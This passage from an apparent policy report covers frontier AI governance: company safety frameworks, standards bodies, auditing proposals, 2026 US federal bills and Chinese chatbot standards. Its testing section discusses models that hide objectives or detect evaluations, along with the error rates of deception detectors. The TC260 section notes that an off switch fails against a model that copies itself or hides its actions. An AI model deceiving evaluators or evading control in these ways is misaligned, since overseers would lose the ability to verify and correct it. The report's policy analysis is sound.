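Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and almost all scored zero on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. Seven of the twelve did not provide for internal audit.

The researchers graded what companies promised, not what they did, so a careless company with a well-written framework would outscore a careful one with a terse framework. xAI, for example, had promised to share its test results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The rankings depend heavily on what the graders count. Another project, AI Lab Watch, looked beyond the frameworks and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%.

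The vague wording matters more to a California regulator than the rankings. A promise to use "appropriate" measures scores poorly in the study because it is vague, and that vagueness also makes it hard to enforce under SB 53.

### Which questions are ready for a standard

A formal standard could replace some of that vague wording with common tests. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, asked 50 experts whether standards bodies could write such tests, using bias in large language models as an example. The experts respected the bodies' procedures but doubted their speed. One estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable in a committee. Efforts to include more people had also slowed the work, because new members reopened questions that the committee had nearly settled.

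Cihon's worry that AI laboratories were missing from standards work still applied. Interviewees said that some large technology companies paid people to work on standards full time, while OpenAI and several other leading developers were largely absent. Companies had to help write common internet standards because computers cannot exchange data without them, but an AI model works without a safety standard, so its developer does not have the same need to take part.

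Roberts and Ziosi therefore propose that ISO and IEC write standards on "trailing-edge" questions, where good practice is fairly settled, such as who in a company must assess risks and what records to keep. Faster organisations, such as industry consortia and government AI institutes, would handle "leading-edge" questions, including the tests themselves. For example, a standard might require every developer to test for biological risk before release, and a government institute would publish new test questions each year.

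That is probably the most realistic arrangement, but it gives formal committees the management standards that reveal least about whether a product is safe. If a law cited such a standard, the institute could also change companies' legal duties by revising the tests, without the broad vote that ISO requires. The interviews are also only indirect evidence about catastrophic risk, because experts are more likely to agree that helping someone build a weapon is harmful than on what counts as fair. One interviewee observed that a standard based on the American four-fifths rule would be illegal to use in Britain.

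### What behavioural tests can prove

Faster committees would not help if the tests cannot support the conclusions people draw from them. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make this argument about behavioural tests in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. Such tests can show that a model has an ability, because one success is enough, and can measure bias or reliability fairly well. But they cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one during testing produces the same results as a model without one.

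Test statistics alone cannot rule out deception by a model. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and the model never tries to deceive anyone. If the tests resemble real use, the developer can be 95% confident that the model tries to deceive people in less than about 0.3% of tasks, which still allows up to about 30,000 attempts in ten million tasks. The calculation is invalid if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, and researchers have already found models that distinguish tests from real use.

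Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments and compared the evidence each seemed to rely on with the access that outside testers normally get. They rated SB 53 among the worst, because checking claims about catastrophic capability would require access to a model's inner workings that few outsiders have. They want laws to limit the weight given to behavioural evidence, and developers to let evaluators examine a model's internal signals as well.

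In one set of experiments they cite, simple detectors that read those signals caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But if only one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, the detectors would wrongly flag about ten honest answers for every deceptive one they caught. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap on their own.

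They are right about what testing can prove but overstate what the laws require. SB 53 requires a company to describe and follow its approach to catastrophic risk, not to prove that its model has no hidden objectives. They also suggest that California dropped civil penalties when SB 53 followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but SB 53 has penalties of up to $1 million. The danger they identify would be greatest if a standards body certified models as safe on the basis of behavioural tests, and a legislature then attached a legal presumption or safe harbour to the certificate.

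### Auditing the company as well as the model

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine the whole company. They would interview staff and have access to non-public records, the training process and, where necessary, the model's internals. They would check whether the company's claims were true and whether its practices met its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

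Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by how much confidence an outsider can place in them. At the lowest of four levels, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At the second level, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors use more confidential information and assess the whole company. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

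The proposal addresses several problems that undermined older inspection systems. PIP's auditors announced their visits and did not look at the company's invoices, and Celotex paid the laboratory that tested its insulation. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited, and find ways to avoid depending on those companies for income. A separate body would inspect the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, like the American board that oversees accounting firms. Audit findings would expire automatically when the model or the company changed too much.

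Many contributors work for organisations that assess AI or might do so, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, a testing company that grew out of Underwriters Laboratories. They therefore have an interest in a larger market for audits. The design may still be sound, but it depends on agreed criteria, because an auditor can verify that a company blocked 99% of dangerous requests without knowing whether 99% is enough.

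### The federal proposals of 2026

Congress could replace the state laws with a federal one that decides who sets the criteria. A bipartisan group in the House introduced the leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would require large developers to publish and follow a framework, as California does, but a new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for its contents. The under secretary would have 180 days to do so (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The framework would also have to incorporate widely accepted standards and practices, whereas California only requires a company to describe its approach to them.

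Large developers would undergo a yearly compliance audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain an independent verifier licensed by the under secretary. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

The verifier would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. Weighing economic gains against a chance of mass deaths is a strange task for an auditor, and a profitable enough model might justify a great deal of danger. The bill also lets the under secretary raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but apparently not lower it, so a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to stay below the threshold could escape the law.

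In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should block or reverse the release of any that failed to meet high safety standards. That month, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for regular risk reports and independent evaluators. But the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, would make it much harder to block a model than Amodei's comparison suggested.

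Amodei then set out a tougher plan on 30 November. He called it an "early outline" of legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the details. The table compares the three proposals.

| | FRONTIER Act, July | Leaked Anthropic draft, October | Amodei's plan, November |
|---|---|---|---|
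| Who sets the requirements | Congress, with an under secretary of commerce adding minimum requirements | Congress alone | Congress, with the technical details still open |
| Who tests or audits | Auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Evaluators that register with the Commerce Department | Government agencies or organisations they license, plus evaluators embedded in each company |
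| Who can stop a model | The secretary of commerce, for 45 days provisionally or 90 days by a renewable final order | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| When | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | "Unacceptable risk to the public" |

None of the three names a body to write the detailed tests. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because the under secretary could require a particular method by rule and the Act's framework duty would bring in outside standards.

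Safety advocates attacked the leaked Anthropic draft. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that it set the threshold for mass casualties at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Hashim (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that a court would have to consider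 how blocking a model might harm its developer, users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it on the market.

One argument for involving a court is that a government with the power to block models could use it to punish a company it dislikes. Hashim attributes the draft's caution to Anthropic's own treatment by the executive branch. But the FRONTIER Act addresses the same danger by making the secretary justify an order at a hearing and allowing an appeal to the courts. Hashim also credits Anthropic's draft with better provisions on security and on AI systems that automate AI research. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would rewrite part of the draft.

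The November plan went further than either bill. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or used a new one internally. A waiting period might also keep them from immediately using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using a new model for such research, and it postponed its next training run from November to January to improve security. Amodei believes that good practice at one company can lead others to improve as they compete for staff and customers, a more optimistic view of market forces than Cihon's. But he warned against relying on self-regulation alone, because a single company that defects could endanger the public.

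Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, an article in the conservative National Review, that Amodei was asking the government to impose his own rules on all frontier companies and that his proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic. Suspicion of his proposals is reasonable, since a leading developer can afford compliance costs that might stop a newcomer. But the FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds would spare small companies its heaviest duties.

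OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But a safety group told Roll Call that an earlier draft, which the sponsors released in June, did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Another criticism applies to any law that relies on audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the evaluations, comparable reports and third-party audits in a federal blueprint from OpenAI relied on methods that "do not yet exist". The FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline would be demanding even for a regulator that had such methods, and ISO allows a committee six times as long.

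The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed.

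## China: state-led standards for generative AI

American frontier developers set most of their own safety thresholds. In China, a committee guided by the internet regulator sets numerical thresholds for generative AI, and officials rely on them when deciding whether a company may release a chatbot to the public. These thresholds mainly govern what a chatbot says, especially about politics. China's guidance on catastrophic risks is still voluntary.

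### Mandatory and recommended standards

China adopted its Standardization Law in 1988 and rewrote it in 2017. *Standardization Law of People’s Republic of China* (2017), a translation by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, divides national standards into mandatory and recommended ones. The numbers of mandatory standards begin with GB, from *guobiao* ("national standard"), and those of recommended standards begin with GB/T.

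Mandatory (GB) standards cover matters such as health, safety, national security and the environment. It is illegal to make, sell or import a product, or supply a service, that does not meet them. A GB standard for a product therefore counts as a technical regulation in world trade law, although it is called a standard. The government only "encourages" companies to adopt recommended standards, but companies must disclose which standards they follow and are liable under civil law if their products fail to meet them. California's SB 53 similarly holds AI developers to their published frameworks.

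The state plays a much larger role in this system than in the American or European one. For a mandatory standard, a ministry proposes the project and organises the drafting, and the State Council, China's cabinet, approves publication or delegates the decision. For a recommended national standard, a committee of interested parties writes the text, but a government department is in charge and issues the standard. The 2017 reform gave industry associations more freedom to publish their own standards. The law also makes the text of every mandatory standard free to read, which avoids the American and European disputes over having to pay to read the law.

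National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) writes many of China's AI security standards. It formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China. In practice, it works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which has more power over online services, data and AI than any other Chinese regulator, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). The CAC therefore steers the drafting of the AI standards it applies.

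### Labels on AI-generated content

Lei Jun, the founder of the electronics company Xiaomi, became a well-known victim of AI voice imitation. In fake recordings, he appeared to complain about traffic jams and holiday dates and to insult people. The videos drew more than 120 million views, according to Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*.

In March 2025 the CAC and three other agencies issued rules on labelling such material. A mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, supplied the technical detail, and both took effect on 1 September 2025. They require two kinds of label:

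- **Explicit labels** are for people to see or hear. They apply to text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes that could mislead the public. On a picture, the characters must be at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side, or 54 pixels on an image 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high. A video must show its label at the start for at least two seconds. An audio file can carry a spoken notice or the Morse code for "AI".
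- **Implicit labels** are for software. The company that generates the file records in its metadata that the content came from AI and which company is responsible.

Online platforms do much of the checking. If a social network finds an implicit label in an uploaded video, it must tell viewers that the video is AI-generated. If it finds no such label but the user declares that AI made the video, it marks the video as "possibly" AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the network detects other traces of AI, it marks the video as "suspected". App stores must check how the AI apps they distribute apply labels, according to the law firm DS Avocats. The rules also ban maliciously removing, forging or hiding labels, and supplying tools to do so, according to Rahmat Lim's *China further regulates AI-generated content*.

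Labelling should work fairly well for ordinary users of large Chinese services. It is much weaker against a determined fraudster, who can run a model on a private computer and add no label. A screenshot also does not keep the metadata, so the platform has to rely on detection software that makes mistakes. The rules let a user request a copy without an explicit label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the company keeps a record for at least six months.

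### The tests a chatbot must pass

Since August 2023, a regulation has required companies to assess the security of generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and to file those services with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The regulation did not specify what a safe service was. The standards committee TC260 did so in TC260-003, a technical document published on 29 February 2024 that ranks below a national standard. In April 2025, the government issued a fuller version as a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect that November.

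The table gives the main thresholds in State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | A random sample of no fixed size | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
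| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions designed to produce risky content | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% safe |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

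An answer counts as safe if it avoids 31 listed risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state, harm to the national image, terrorism and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, and the other fourteen include infringing copyright, invading privacy and giving inaccurate medical information. The company must also keep a library of at least 10,000 banned or suspect keywords and update it every week.

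The two tests of refusals create opposing incentives. A cautious company might make its chatbot decline anything political, but the questions the chatbot should answer must include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so the company has to train it to discuss these subjects acceptably.

The pass marks apply to overall rates, so a chatbot can pass despite a serious weakness. Suppose a bank of 500 questions that a chatbot should refuse contains 20 on promoting terrorism, the minimum for that risk. A chatbot that answered all 20 and refused the other 480 would have a refusal rate of 96% and pass. CAC officials may still catch the problem, because they also test chatbots with their own questions.

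### How a recommended standard becomes compulsory in practice

No law requires a company to follow GB/T 45654. Of the thresholds in the table, only the 5% limit for data sources and the 90% mark for safe answers are among the standard's main requirements. The others come from an appendix labelled "for reference".

Regulators enforce these figures through the filing process. A company applies to the CAC's office in its province and submits a report on its security assessment, along with its keywords and test questions. Under TC260-003, companies were to use the tests in that document for the report, and the introduction to GB/T 45654 links the newer standard to filing, testing and evaluation. The provincial office reviews the application and passes it to the national regulator, which decides. By the end of March 2025, the CAC had accepted 346 services. A company that only builds an app on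 a service already on the list can usually complete a simpler registration.

A company could in theory propose different tests, but it would have to persuade officials who use the standard as their own reference, while its competitors launched using the standard's tests. This arrangement is much like the accepted means of compliance described for the helmet standard H 100, except that the company needs the regulator's decision before it can offer its service to the public.

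### Framework 2.0 and loss of control

TC260 deals with more extreme dangers in its AI Safety Governance Framework. It issued the first version in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later, together with the national computer emergency response centre. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to NIST's risk framework because both offer non-binding guidance. Version 2.0 covers nearly 30 risks and pairs them with technical countermeasures. It also proposes grading each system by its intelligence, purpose and scale of use.

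Version 2.0 made preventing loss of control one of TC260's governing principles. An appendix on trustworthy AI begins with this principle and recommends human control at critical stages so that people make the final decision. For "extreme situations", TC260 suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control", which would presumably let an operator shut a system down immediately. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap", as China Daily (2025) reported.

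An off switch is a sensible precaution for a system running on its operator's own computers, but it would be little use against a model that had copied itself elsewhere or hidden its actions from the operator. Version 2.0 also offers little on models that anyone can download and modify, which Chinese companies publish in large numbers. It acknowledges that criminals could turn these into malicious models, but proposes little more than better assessment of how flaws spread. It is more concrete about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, advising developers to keep sensitive material on them out of the training data.

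The committee has already replaced this version with TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September. The preface warns that AI is showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, possibly beyond what people can predict or control. The new version also adds a risk-management framework for AI agents. It is voluntary too, but Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, expects regulators to use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies, according to Hangzhou Net's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

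### Plans for a national AI law

China has detailed rules for particular uses of AI but no single national AI law (Caixin, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026). On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, said the government would speed up work on a "foundational, comprehensive" law that would draw on the country's experience of governing AI. Wang said the government would also establish safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

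*如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (Zhou, 2026) gives the fullest account of the plan. Officials would periodically review the rules and change those that no longer fitted the technology. Companies would get transition periods, compliance advice and regulatory sandboxes, where they could test products under supervision with some tolerance for mistakes. The agency also wants developers to disclose risks promptly and report safety incidents. Neither Caixin nor Zhou reported a date for a draft law, and the announcement does not specify whether the life-cycle standards will be mandatory.

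### Arguments for and against the Chinese approach

Supporters of China's state-led approach can point to its speed. TC260 published its tests for chatbots about six months after the regulation that needed them took effect, and the national standard followed 14 months later. The EU's first harmonised standard for AI took about 38 months from request to publication. Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn its framework into binding standards and other regulatory tools much faster than the United States would with NIST's framework. Ten days after releasing version 2.0 of the framework, TC260 was recruiting organisations to draft a formal standard on grading risks.

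Clarity is another advantage. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* praises the labelling standard as a move from broad rules to precise ones. A company can measure the height of a label or count refusals, whereas a European provider must still decide what level of accuracy is "appropriate".

China can also try out technical rules before putting them in a permanent law. Wen describes three versions of the framework in three years as "small, fast steps". Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies likewise praised this "agile governance" and its room for error in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), though his institute helped to write the framework. The description fits the chatbot tests, because TC260 used their main thresholds for more than a year before they entered a national standard. It fits labelling less well, because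 regulations made labels a legal duty before the mandatory standard set their format.

The most basic criticism is that China's binding AI regulations have had control of politically sensitive content as their "core driver", according to Sheehan and Singer, with privacy and discrimination secondary. The test therefore counts answers that harm the national image and answers that promote terrorism under the same pass mark. A chatbot can improve its score by censoring more reliably, so a high score is ambiguous evidence of safety.

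Few outsiders help write the standards. The preface to GB/T 45654 lists 41 drafting organisations, all Chinese. Twenty-three are companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, and most of the others are universities, laboratories and state bodies. None appears to represent consumers. TC260 has admitted some foreign companies to its working groups since 2016, but the public may have little time to respond to its drafts. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on AI Browser Security Practice* (2026) records a two-week comment period for guidelines on AI browsers. The WTO's code for standards provides for 60 days.

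Other countries have more influence over China's proposals when it takes them to international bodies. The government says it has led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Forty-nine of these deal with particular applications, such as smart cities and manufacturing, so the total is a poor measure of China's influence on safety.

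Enforcement is also uncertain. In its introduction to the translated standard, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, doubted that officials could enforce the stricter parts of GB/T 45654 while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the CAC, acknowledged some of the difficulty when he told state television that China still lacked routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails.

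The largest gap in China's standards is their coverage of severe risks. In October 2025 Sheehan and Singer judged that China's system for evaluating these risks lagged behind the American one. None of the 31 risks in GB/T 45654 explicitly covers loss of human control over a model or help with building weapons, although some weapons questions could fall under national security. TC260 could add weapons questions to the test bank fairly easily, but testing for loss of control would be much harder because a model may recognise that it is being tested.
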